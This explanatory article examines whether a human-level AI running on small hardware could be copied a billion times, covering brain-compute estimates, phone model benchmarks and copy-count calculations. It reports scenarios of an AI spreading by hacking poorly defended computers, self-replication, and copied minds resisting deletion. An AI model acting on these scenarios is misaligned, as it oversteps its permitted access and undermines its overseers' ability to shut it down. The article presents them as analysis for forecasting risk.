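# Could a human-level AI that runs on small hardware be copied a billion times, and what could the copies do?

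## What is the argument that one AI could become a billion?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, and anyone with a computer can copy software. Suppose engineers build a human-level AI, one that can do nearly all the intellectual work a capable person can, at a similar pace or faster. If it ran on a processor like the one in a smartphone, enough machines to run a billion copies would already exist, and making each copy would take little more than copying a file. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have debated versions of this idea since at least 2008, at first about software copies of human brains and later about AI systems like those companies now sell.

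The AI need not be cleverer than people, because the argument rests on numbers. In steps, it runs:

1. A human-level AI runs on a small, common processor.
2. Anyone who holds the AI's files can copy them at almost no cost.
3. Enough such processors exist, or the AI or its owners can obtain them.
4. The copies can work together.
5. Therefore one system could soon match or exceed the human workforce.

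The claims about processor size and the resources needed for copying are engineering claims, which engineers could settle by running and copying a working model on a real chip and timing both. The claim about supply also involves behaviour. The world's processors can be counted, but whether an AI or its owner could get hold of them depends on what sellers, device owners, security staff and courts do. Cooperation among the copies depends mostly on behaviour, including whether they would share aims, believe one another's reports and keep to a plan. It also depends on an engineering question called parallelizability, which is how far a piece of work can be divided among workers who act at the same time.

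A copy here means one running instance of the AI, with its own task and its own working memory. Copies do not sleep, so one that works at human pace through all 168 hours of a week puts in the hours of about four people on 40-hour weeks. A billion copies would supply the hours of about 4.2 billion workers, more than the roughly three and a half billion people who now have jobs. A more careful measure, which accounts for output as well as hours, is the worker-equivalent, the amount of AI running time needed to do one person's working day of tasks. A slow or error-prone copy may amount to much less than one worker-equivalent and a fast one to many, so we can't tell how much work a billion copies could do without estimating how many worker-equivalents each one supplies.

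### Training once, running many times

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer feeds the network a vast amount of text and other data and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the network's output. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has that file and a suitable machine can run the model.

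Running a trained model is called inference. The machine loads the weights into memory, takes in text as tokens (a token is about three quarters of an English word) and produces its answer one token at a time. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chip performs each second, written FLOP/s, and on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read from memory each second. Bandwidth is often the tighter limit for language models because the chip has to read the weights again for every new token. A smartphone-class processor draws a few watts and has several gigabytes of memory. For the first premise to hold, the weights of a human-level AI must fit into that memory, and the chip must process them fast enough to keep up with a person.

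By contrast, a person takes about two decades to raise and educate before joining the workforce, and the next person has to start from the beginning. The researcher Carl Shulman described this difference in a 2008 debate, later collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He wrote that if minds were software, it would make no sense to teach each of them separately a new programming language or accounting rule. An investor would pay for one to study, then copy it. An AI's weights can be copied in the same way, so every copy starts with everything the original learned in training.

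A weights file on a disk does nothing until it is run, and each running copy needs memory, processor time and electricity for as long as it works. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, a short early statement of the argument, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) treat hardware as the limit on the number of copies. Digital minds would multiply "to fill the available hardware base", either by purchase, until one more AI earned less than its computing cost, or by other means such as hacking. Growth by purchase therefore stops at some point, and sooner if each extra copy has less valuable work left to do. That limit doesn't apply to growth by hacking, because somebody else pays for the machine and the power. Researchers call it self-replication when an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine, however it got the machine.

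### The 2008 debate about copied minds

In the last weeks of 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their blogs about how suddenly machine intelligence might change the world. Hanson's example was the brain emulation, a program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain from a detailed scan. He largely took mass copying for granted, and expected emulations and their owners to dominate the economy soon after the price of an emulation fell below human wages. But he doubted that any single project would end up in charge, because information would leak and rivals would copy the leader, who he thought was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead.

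Shulman, writing as a guest, thought Hanson had missed what happens inside the leading project. Once it can run an emulated engineer for less than an engineer's wage, it no longer has a shortage of engineers, only of computers. A government that handed over a large share of its server farms could have "many millions of copies" at work immediately. He wrote the consequence as a small model. Let *s* be the researcher-years spent so far on improving the software, *h* the hardware available, and *e* the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

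ds/dt = h · e(s)

because *h* times *e* is the number of researchers at work at any moment. Better software raises *e*, which adds researchers, who improve the software.

The outcome depends on how steeply *e* rises with *s*. This can be expressed as the returns to research effort, *r*, where each doubling of *s* multiplies *e* by 2 to the power *r*. When *r* is 1, research effort doubles at a steady rate. When *r* is above 1, research labour grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer. More hardware speeds up progress at any *r* but doesn't change *r*, so a process with poor returns still slows down, though from a faster start. Shulman's expectation that ten times more hardware would turn slow progress into an explosion therefore doesn't follow in this simple form.

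Shulman and Hanson disagreed about whether the copies would cooperate. Shulman argued that copies of one carefully chosen, loyal person would start with identical aims, which would make them an unusually solid bloc. Hanson doubted that early copies would hold a strong cartel together, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Shulman replied with an invented case. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice live in a Google server farm, a new programming language makes their skill obsolete, and Google is about to delete them to make room for copies of Bob. If they accept deletion, somebody has a degree of control over copied minds that could also be used for conquest. If they resist, whoever owns the hardware is in trouble. (Shulman discussed tightly bound groups of copies further in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010).) The case relies on a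 human fear of death, though, and it isn't obvious how much of it applies to a trained model that never had a human life.

Yudkowsky was thinking about AI written from scratch, and he contributed the idea that it could suddenly gain far more hardware. He imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take another fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or finds a product that sells well enough to rent a great many. He pointed out that human ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, though he offered no calculation for the five minutes. He thought the extra hardware mattered mainly because it could run one larger mind. He put less weight on having many minds, arguing that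 four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, and that a thousand scientists who have between them read every paper in a field are not equivalent to one who has read them all. In a comment the same month, he also guessed that a mind of roughly human ability might fit on an ordinary desktop computer, an early form of the small-processor premise, but added that he had "no real numbers behind it".

### Hardware overhang

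None of this explains why so much spare hardware would be available when the AI arrives. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) gives a reason. It starts from a popular forecast that computers will match the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, that the software will follow within two decades of that, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, set out his and Shulman's reply in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010).

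The forecast is weakest where it moves from hardware to software, because having a fast computer does not mean knowing how to program a mind. Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without anything like a matching gain in machine intelligence. Perhaps the main obstacle is the need for rare insights and slow experiments that come one after another. Either way, a human-level AI needs both adequate hardware and adequate software, and one of them will be ready last.

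Suppose hardware is the last thing needed to build a human-level AI. People already know how to write the program, so they build the AI as soon as the largest computer they can afford is just big enough to run it, which leaves no room for a second copy. The number of copies then grows only as fast as chipmakers produce better chips. James Miller, another guest in the 2008 debate, had described a first AI of this kind. In his example, a group spends $300 million on off-peak computing, which gets it about $3 billion worth of machines for a thousand hours. The resulting AI needs ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one.

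Suppose the software is the last part of a human-level AI to be developed. Chips became powerful and cheap enough to run one years ago and have kept getting cheaper, but nobody has known how to write it. By the time someone does, there are enough computers to run many copies immediately. Sandberg called this stock of computers a hardware overhang. Its size depends on the length of the delay. If the price of computing halves every two years, then after a delay of *d* years the money that would once have run one copy runs 2 to the power *d*/2 copies. A delay of twenty years gives about a thousand copies. A billion copies takes thirty halvings, or sixty years, unless the project can also spend more or get hold of other people's machines.

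So an early arrival should be fairly gradual and a late one abrupt. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one. He considered the abrupt case the dangerous one, because it would come after years of disappointment, when most societies would be unprepared. In a 2012 book chapter, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called the same idea "computing overhang".

However, Sandberg argued that software might be the bottleneck because 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot beat 1,000 working for ten. If that is true of people, it should also be true of copies, and the overhang would then add a huge number of researchers to a field where extra researchers don't help much. Copies that think faster than people would partly avoid this problem by shortening each step, but they would still have to wait for experiments that take a month.

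The history since 2010 also fits neither case neatly. Developers have made much of their progress by training bigger models on more chips, close to the limit of what they can afford, which looks like Sandberg's gradual case with no hardware to spare. But his case assumed that creating the AI takes a computer about the size of the one needed to run it. Training a current model takes far more computation than running one copy, so the cluster that trained it can run many copies the day training ends. The writer Holden Karnofsky later used this point to estimate several hundred million copies. This kind of overhang doesn't require the software to be late, but it does depend on how the AI learns. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, observed that the ratio of training computation to running computation is about seven orders of magnitude lower when estimated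 from human brains than when extrapolated from language models. An AI that learned with as little computation as a child would leave its makers far fewer spare machines, unless they had bought them for something else.

### Data centres or phones

People tend to use the same description for two different scenarios. In one, a developer runs a vast number of copies in its own data centres. In the other, copies run on ordinary devices anywhere, with or without the owners' consent.

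The data-centre scenario does not require an AI that runs on a small processor. Even if each copy needs a whole rack of expensive chips, a company with enough racks can run a great many. The number of copies is the fleet's total computing capacity divided by the capacity one copy uses. The company decides how many to start and can, at least in principle, switch them off. The company also does not have to wait for new chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a loop in which AI that does AI research speeds up progress through better software alone, and concludes that if such a loop is possible, hardware limits would not stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

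Chips in a data centre can pool their memory over fast links, but a phone that cannot hold the AI's weights is of little use to it, however many other phones there are. If the weights do fit, the AI becomes harder to control. Byrnes makes a similar argument about gaming PCs. He argues that regulation and monitoring might plausibly prevent a dangerous AI that needs thousands of high-end chips, but much less plausibly one that runs on a gaming PC. He also argues that if one gaming PC is enough, the overhang already exists, so inventing human-level AI sooner would add very little safety, contrary to the common view that it would give the overhang less time to build up.

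One objection is that the first human-level AI will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's biggest cluster. Byrnes replies that most experiments run on small machines, so a startup or university group might find the crucial method first and get it working on the hardware it has. That could happen, though investment in AI currently favours large clusters. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC from early 2023 is enough for a human-level AI, but only after people or the AI itself have spent a few years making its algorithm more efficient. So even if he is right, copies could fill data centres some years before they fill phones.

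## How little hardware could a human-level AI run on?

Nobody can directly test whether a human-level AI could run on a small processor until such an AI exists. Researchers have instead drawn on evidence from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, and from the small models that people can already run on their own machines.

### Counting the brain's signals

Much of the debate goes back to an estimate in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations a second) is enough to do any mental task a person can do. He is a philosopher by training and consulted more than 30 experts.

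The method Carlsmith trusted most is to count the signals that brain cells, called neurons, send each other across connections called synapses. A program that reproduced which signals each neuron sends, and when, should do the same work as the brain even if it left out most of the chemistry inside the cell. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary, estimates the computing power this would need. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal's effect on the neuron that receives it gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The program must also work out when each neuron should fire. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons, that takes another 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought learning would probably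 fit within the same range, and that the brain's slower and less precise kinds of signalling would add little.

Carlsmith's range runs from a tenth of what one data-centre chip of 2020 could do to what a thousand of those chips could do. Estimates based on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, vary even more. The roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and his figure scales up to 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict how real retinal cells fire need more computation, which scales up to between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith took the larger numbers as weak evidence that his range was too low. But on balance he found the reasons for going lower more convincing, because neurons are noisy and duplicate each other's work, and evolution could never redesign the brain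 from scratch. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that doing what the brain does takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

These figures estimate how much computing power is enough, and the minimum could be much smaller. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which doesn't show whether fewer would have been enough. He also assumed that the computer has all the memory it needs and can access it fast enough, which is often not true of real machines. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once ran a brain simulation whose synapses would have taken up 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have room to store them, so his program recomputed the anatomy at every step. Because of such limits, Carlsmith warned readers not to infer from his FLOP/s figures which actual computers could match a person.

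### The case for one gaming card

Byrnes made that inference anyway in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, and also estimated the memory needed. He thinks the brain's synapse count is much closer to 10¹⁴ than 10¹⁵ and that firing rates are nearer the low end, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second. He allows one FLOP per signal. On one account of how a neuron processes its inputs, the operation amounts to a few logical ANDs and ORs.

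So 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would pay for a fairly direct imitation of the brain's neurons. Byrnes calls this a very conservative upper bound because he doesn't expect anyone to need a direct imitation. A laptop can multiply two numbers, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes vastly longer. He later added a case from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to do so on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster, while rougher imitations had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes would knock off perhaps another factor of 100 for programming the brain's methods directly, though he admits he has no justification for that number. (Even the rough imitations needed a machine eight times faster than the console.)

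One Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, can do 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is close to the bound of 10¹⁴.

His memory estimate starts from GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion weights. He guessed that it would compress to 100 GB and held about 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar, celebrity gossip and so on as any one person. A person's knowledge of that kind would then fit in about 1 GB. If a tenth of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) stores it, the whole cortex stores about 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with about 10 GB. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 GB a second from its memory, so it could read all 10 GB a hundred times a second.

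In June 2024, Byrnes raised his figure from 10 GB to "≲ 100 GB" after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes said this hardly changed his conclusion, which seems too relaxed. An AI that needed all 100 GB wouldn't fit in the card's 24 GB of memory, and even a card with enough room could read through it only ten times a second at the same memory speed. Still, 100 GB is an upper limit rather than a best guess, and most of a person's memories are probably inactive until something triggers them. An AI that worked the same way could keep the inactive part in slower storage.

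Yudkowsky's guess is far lower. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably get a human-equivalent AI to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes could find no written argument for this. He doubts that a 286 would be enough, because it can address only 16 MB of memory and would be too slow to do even a few operations on each pixel of a live video feed. Yudkowsky also thought that people might need a hundred years, or a thousand, to get close to running one on the 1995 computer. So even if he is right, we can't infer much about the hardware that the first human-level systems would need.

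The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a better reason to take low figures seriously. A program much smaller than an insect's brain now plays chess better than any human, though people used to think the game drew on the whole of a player's intellect. Byrnes checked the sizes and found this plausible, since a superhuman chess program has under 50 million weights and a honey bee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that something only as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would do science better than human scientists. Nobody knows whether science resembles chess in this way. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus didn't seem to think so in early 2023. Their median forecast for the computing power needed to run an AI at human parity, five years after its first demonstration, was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 3,600 gaming cards.

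### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brains and computing hardware, objected in the comments on Byrnes's post. He agreed that the brain handles about 10¹⁴ signals a second but thought Byrnes had misjudged what a graphics card can do with them.

A card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. The brain's connections would make a mostly empty grid, because each neuron connects to few of the others. If a card treats that grid as full, most of its multiplications involve zeros. Cannell estimated that at most one in ten places in the cortex's grid holds a real connection. At one in ten, the grid has 10¹⁵ places, and going through them all 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

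Memory bandwidth is an even tighter limit. When a card multiplies two matrices, it fetches each weight once and uses it many times. Running a single mind one thought at a time only involves multiplying a matrix by a vector, so the card uses each weight once and then has to wait for the next. Cannell estimates that such a network needs about one byte of bandwidth for every FLOP, or 10¹⁴ bytes a second. An RTX 4090 supplies 10¹², so one brain-sized network would need about 100 cards, however fast each can multiply.

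Cannell expected Byrnes to answer that the brain holds far less than 10¹⁴ bytes of information. Cannell accepted that, but said it has little to do with how big an efficient circuit must be, because compactly stored information usually takes more work to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to run all of its weights to look up a single point. A bulkier index finds the point in a few steps. Cannell believes the brain uses the bulky form because it takes less work to run, and that compressing its contents into 10 GB would therefore require more arithmetic.

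Byrnes tested this against GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. If Cannell were right, the brain should get much more thinking out of each operation than GPT-3 does. Running GPT-3 once forwards and once backwards takes about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A tenth of the cortex, working for the third of a second that a thought might take, uses about 3 × 10¹². On those numbers, the brain needs ten times as many operations. Cannell instead estimated 8 × 10¹¹ for GPT-3 and a range for the brain's language areas that included that figure, so he called the two roughly equal. He added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth of the data. Byrnes also denied that a programmer would have to copy the brain's wiring, since a cluster of a hundred neurons might do something that a graphics card could do in a few steps.

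It is hard to say which man is right. The GPT-3 comparison weakens the claim that compact storage must require more arithmetic, but it treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to about a third of a second of human thought, which is part of what they disagree about. It also doesn't answer the bandwidth point for an AI that reads all its weights at every step, as most language models do. A data centre can get around the bandwidth limit by running many copies off the same weights, so that each fetch serves all of them, but a phone running one copy can't.

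Byrnes concedes that his memory argument might be confused and that counting synapses might be the right approach. In that case, the AI would need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory, which would fill at least 400 RTX 4090s. Memory capacity would then become a problem before memory speed did.

### What a phone can do

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports test results from an iPhone 17 Pro, which has 12 GB of memory and is a much smaller machine than a gaming card. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, scored the answers, and its partner Liquid AI ran the speed tests. Liquid AI makes some of the models that did well, although Artificial Analysis says it validated the method independently.

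One of those models, LFM2.5-2.6B, has 2.6 billion weights. The phone took 8.0 seconds to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens and write 256 more. Developers usually shrink models for phones by rounding each weight to about 4 bits, or roughly 0.54 bytes with overheads. At that size, this model's weights take up about 1.4 GB. The phone wrote at least 32 tokens a second, so if it read all the weights for each token, its memory delivered at least 45 GB a second. A language model does about two FLOP per weight for each token, so the whole test took nearly 7 × 10¹² FLOP, an average of a little under 10¹² a second. The chip's peak must be higher, because it spends part of its time waiting for memory.

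| | Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro, as inferred from the test | about 10¹² | 12 GB | at least 45 GB/s |
| RTX 4090, rated | 8.3 × 10¹³ | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s |
| Human-level AI, Byrnes | at most 10¹⁴ | 10 GB, later up to 100 GB | within one RTX 4090's |
| Brain-sized network, Cannell | 10¹⁷ if run as a full grid | not given | 100,000 GB/s |

Power is also a problem on small devices. A phone runs on a few watts, so a human-level AI on a phone would have to use less power than the brain does. Byrnes told Cannell that energy hardly matters, since a machine that used a thousand times as much power as the brain would cost only about $2 an hour to run, but that argument assumes the machine is plugged into a wall.

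For a language model that writes one token at a time, the bandwidth limit is a simple rule:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

A phone that reads 60 GB a second, a round number in line with the test above, can write at most 30 tokens a second with a model that has 2 GB of weights. Models of about this size are already in use. In *Google AI Edge Gallery*, Willison (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a 2.54 GB download, was fast and useful on an iPhone. Thirty tokens is more than 20 words, so at that rate the phone writes much faster than a person, though writing speed doesn't measure how much work gets done. With 10 GB of weights, Byrnes's original figure for the brain, the limit drops to 6 tokens a second. That might still keep up with speech, but current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

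Some models, called mixtures of experts, run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token. LFM2.5-8B-A1B has about 8 billion weights but uses around one billion at a time. Artificial Analysis reports that it finished the standard test in 5.7 seconds, while two models with 9 billion weights took more than 25 seconds. This design doesn't reduce the memory a model needs, because all 8 billion weights still have to be on the phone.

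The phone also needs room for the model's working memory, a record of the text so far that grows with the text. In the tests, a window of 64,000 tokens, about 48,000 words, didn't fit. A person halfway through a month-long project draws on much more than that, though an AI could keep notes in a file and look things up.

### Small models in 2026

Models that fit into a few gigabytes have improved quickly. Google designed two of its Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, for phones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* (2026) lists the company's own scores for them alongside scores for its larger models and the older Gemma 3 27B, which has 27 billion weights and needs a gaming card.

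| Test | E2B (phone) | E4B (phone) | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4% | 58.6% | 84.3% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5% | 42.5% | 89.2% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0% | 52.0% | 80.0% | 29.1% |
| τ2-bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 29.4% | 57.5% | 86.4% | 6.6% |

The smaller phone model, E2B, beats last year's gaming-card model on all four tests but loses to it on two others, a multilingual knowledge test and one that includes images. Part of the gain comes from letting the new models reason at length before they answer. The gap to the 31B model is still wide, and for E2B it is widest in customer service, where the model has to use tools over several turns.

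Other developers have done better still. Artificial Analysis tested models in the shrunken form a phone would load, and on GPQA Diamond Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67% and Qwen3.5 9B scored 79%. According to the research group Epoch AI, earlier leading models scored as follows on the same test: GPT-4 got 31% in June 2023, o1 got 75% in December 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 79% in February 2025. So on this test, the models that could run on a phone in August 2026 were roughly a year and a half to two years behind the best models. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights (an outside estimate, as OpenAI hasn't published the number), which would make it about 200 times the size of the Qwen model.

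In August 2025, Epoch AI measured how far the best open models (those whose weights anyone can download) that fit on a single gaming card lagged behind the leading models of any size. The average lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond, 7.3 on a broader knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, 6.3 on Artificial Analysis's combined index and 12.4 in LM Arena, where users vote for the answer they prefer. The card was an RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500, so these figures don't measure the lag for phones.

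Many people already have a small model on their phones. Gemini Nano, Google's built-in model for Android, summarises recordings and suggests replies to messages. The Decoder reported in 2026 that it ran on over 140 million devices, and that Google was basing the next version on the Gemma 4 phone models.

### Why an old frontier score isn't a person's job

These lags come from tests, and matching a leading model's old test score is a much weaker achievement than doing a person's work. The lags may therefore not hold for human-level AI. If they did, a gaming card would run one within a year of a data centre doing so, and a phone would follow a year or so later.

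The real lag of small models may be somewhat longer than the measured one because, according to Epoch AI, their developers are more likely to have tuned them to specific benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern for open models in general. Across 17 benchmarks, they were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. Even a few months can bring a lot of progress at the current pace. Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards, writing in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), put the lag of open models at about four months, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

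The tests also leave out most of what a job involves. A GPQA question comes with everything the model needs and a list of possible answers, whereas an employee has to work out what the problem is, keep track of it for weeks and notice when something has gone wrong. When Artificial Analysis chose tests for phone models, it left out the long multi-step tasks it uses for leading models, because small models rarely finish them and score close to zero. Phone models also do poorly on factual recall, with the best getting only 15% of the answers right on one test. Byrnes would say that this matters less than it seems, since he thinks people are ahead of AI mainly in figuring out things they don't know. But figuring things out takes time, and models run slowly on phones. When Nanbeige had one minute to write each answer on the iPhone, its average over five tests fell from 63 to 18, because most of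 its reasoning never finished.

Leading models spend far more computation on a task than a phone could. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports results for coding agents on 30 Android tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 28% of them, averaging about 16 minutes and $12.50 per task. Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its highest setting, solved 40%, averaging about two hours and twenty minutes and $52 per task. With only 30 tasks, the difference in scores could be chance. Prices include profit, so they are only a rough guide to computation. But Byrnes noted in 2023 that eight linked data-centre cards rented for under $10 an hour, and at that rate $52 would pay for more than five hours on all eight. In the time Claude Sonnet 5.5 spent on an average task, a phone writing 30 tokens a second would produce about 250,000 tokens, and from a much weaker model.

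### The first systems or later ones?

If human-level AI grows out of today's language models, the evidence suggests that it will run on small hardware eventually, but not at first. New abilities have appeared first in large models, then within about a year in models that run on a gaming card. Epoch AI attributes this short lag partly to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, so the larger one has to exist first. How soon a human-level AI could run on a phone depends on whether small models can learn to do long, unsupervised work as well as they have learned to answer exam questions. Phone models' near-zero scores on long tasks are discouraging so far, but small models also did very badly on graduate-level science questions only three years ago.

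In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes predicts instead that language models will never reach full human ability, and that someone will find a different, much more efficient way of learning. His evidence is the human cortex, which repeats much the same structure about a hundred million times. People have used it to learn farming, physics and business without needing a new design for each. He guesses that an AI built on the same principles would need roughly one gaming card, both to run and to train from scratch. If so, the first human-level AI might well run on small hardware from the start. Critics reply that if such a method existed, somebody would have found it by now, given the money on offer. Byrnes answers that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has long had a million-dollar prize, and plenty of people have failed to solve it. That is a fair answer, but it only shows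 that the method could exist. His one-card estimate still depends on his reading of the brain, and all the doubts about memory that Cannell raised apply to it.

The iPhone's memory appears to be about a twentieth as fast as that of the RTX 4090 graphics card. If a human-level AI needed all of the card's bandwidth to think at human speed, and its weights somehow fitted into the phone, the phone would have to run day and night for nearly a week to do what a person does in eight hours.

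## How many copies could run at once?

If a phone needed nearly a week to do one working day's tasks, a billion phones would do the work of about 150 million people. Estimates for data centres range from about 100,000 copies to several hundred million. Each estimate is a stock of computing power divided by the amount one copy needs, and both the stock and the assumed amount differ between estimates.

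### Reusing the computers that trained it

The best-known large number comes from Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run "several hundred million copies for about a year each". He adapted his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who had forecast AI progress partly from estimates of the brain's computing power, and he chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036. In his example training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and one copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so

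10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 317 million years

This is an amount of running time, so the number of copies that could run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the cluster could run 317 million copies at once, which is about 6% of the world's working-age population. If it took three months, the cluster must have been four times as powerful and could run nearly 1.3 billion.

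The figures for training compute and running compute could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Karnofsky assumes that running the AI takes a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate, and using her estimate instead cuts the number of copies from 317 million to 32 million. His training run is about ten times larger than the one Cotra expected developers to be able to afford in 2036. He says that using all of her central estimates would give a higher number than his, but they also put the AI's arrival later.

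Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in late 2025 could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At that rate, 10³⁰ FLOP would take roughly 270 years. So Karnofsky's number applies to a future developer with far more hardware than any company has had so far.

It also matters who owns the computers. A developer that rented them and spent its whole budget on training would have to raise the same sum again to run all those copies. It could probably find the money, since by then investors would know that the AI worked.

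### Dividing by the brain

Another method starts from the chips a company already has. Epoch AI used this method in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), mainly to contrast it with one it preferred. It estimated from press reports that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s (a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022) and used 44% of them, about 480,000, to run models. It assumed that the chips reach 5% to 30% of their rated speed, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP a day.

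If a human-level AI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain, then

10²⁵ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 116,000 copies

Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, means the estimate of 116,000 copies could be as high as 12 million or as low as 1,200. Each copy works 24 hours a day, as long as three people working eight-hour days, so 116,000 copies would equal about 350,000 workers.

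### Counting tokens

To get its preferred estimate, Epoch AI divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models could write in a day by the number equivalent to one person's working day.

Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens. The second estimate used ChatGPT's message count, which was around 4 billion a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another quarter for business customers who reach the model through their own software, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion a day. That figure is at least plausible, since Google had reported about 35 trillion a day for its own models.

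It is much harder to say how many tokens a day's work takes. Epoch AI tried two conversions:

- People think at around 380 words a minute. Over eight hours that is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, and 19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers.
- METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to AI models. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's supply is enough for 2.4 to 24 million workers.

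The first conversion treats a GPT-5 token as equal in value to a token of human thought, which may be far from true. The second uses measured work, but only in programming. Epoch AI combined the two and got a median of 7 million worker-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

Chan, Winter and colleagues adapted this method to AI researchers in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They estimated OpenAI's supply at about 10¹³ tokens a day. They based demand on a set of AI research problems on which models had written an average of 500,000 tokens, in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing supply by demand gives 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. By comparison, frontier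 AI companies employ thousands of human researchers.

The 500,000 figure is a weak point in that estimate. A model that runs for up to eight hours has not necessarily done what a good researcher would do in eight hours. Newer systems may also write more tokens. The coding agents that Android Developers tested this year cost between $12.50 and $52 per task. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, that would buy 1.25 to 5.2 million tokens per task.

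| Estimate | Computing power counted | Needed for one copy or worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
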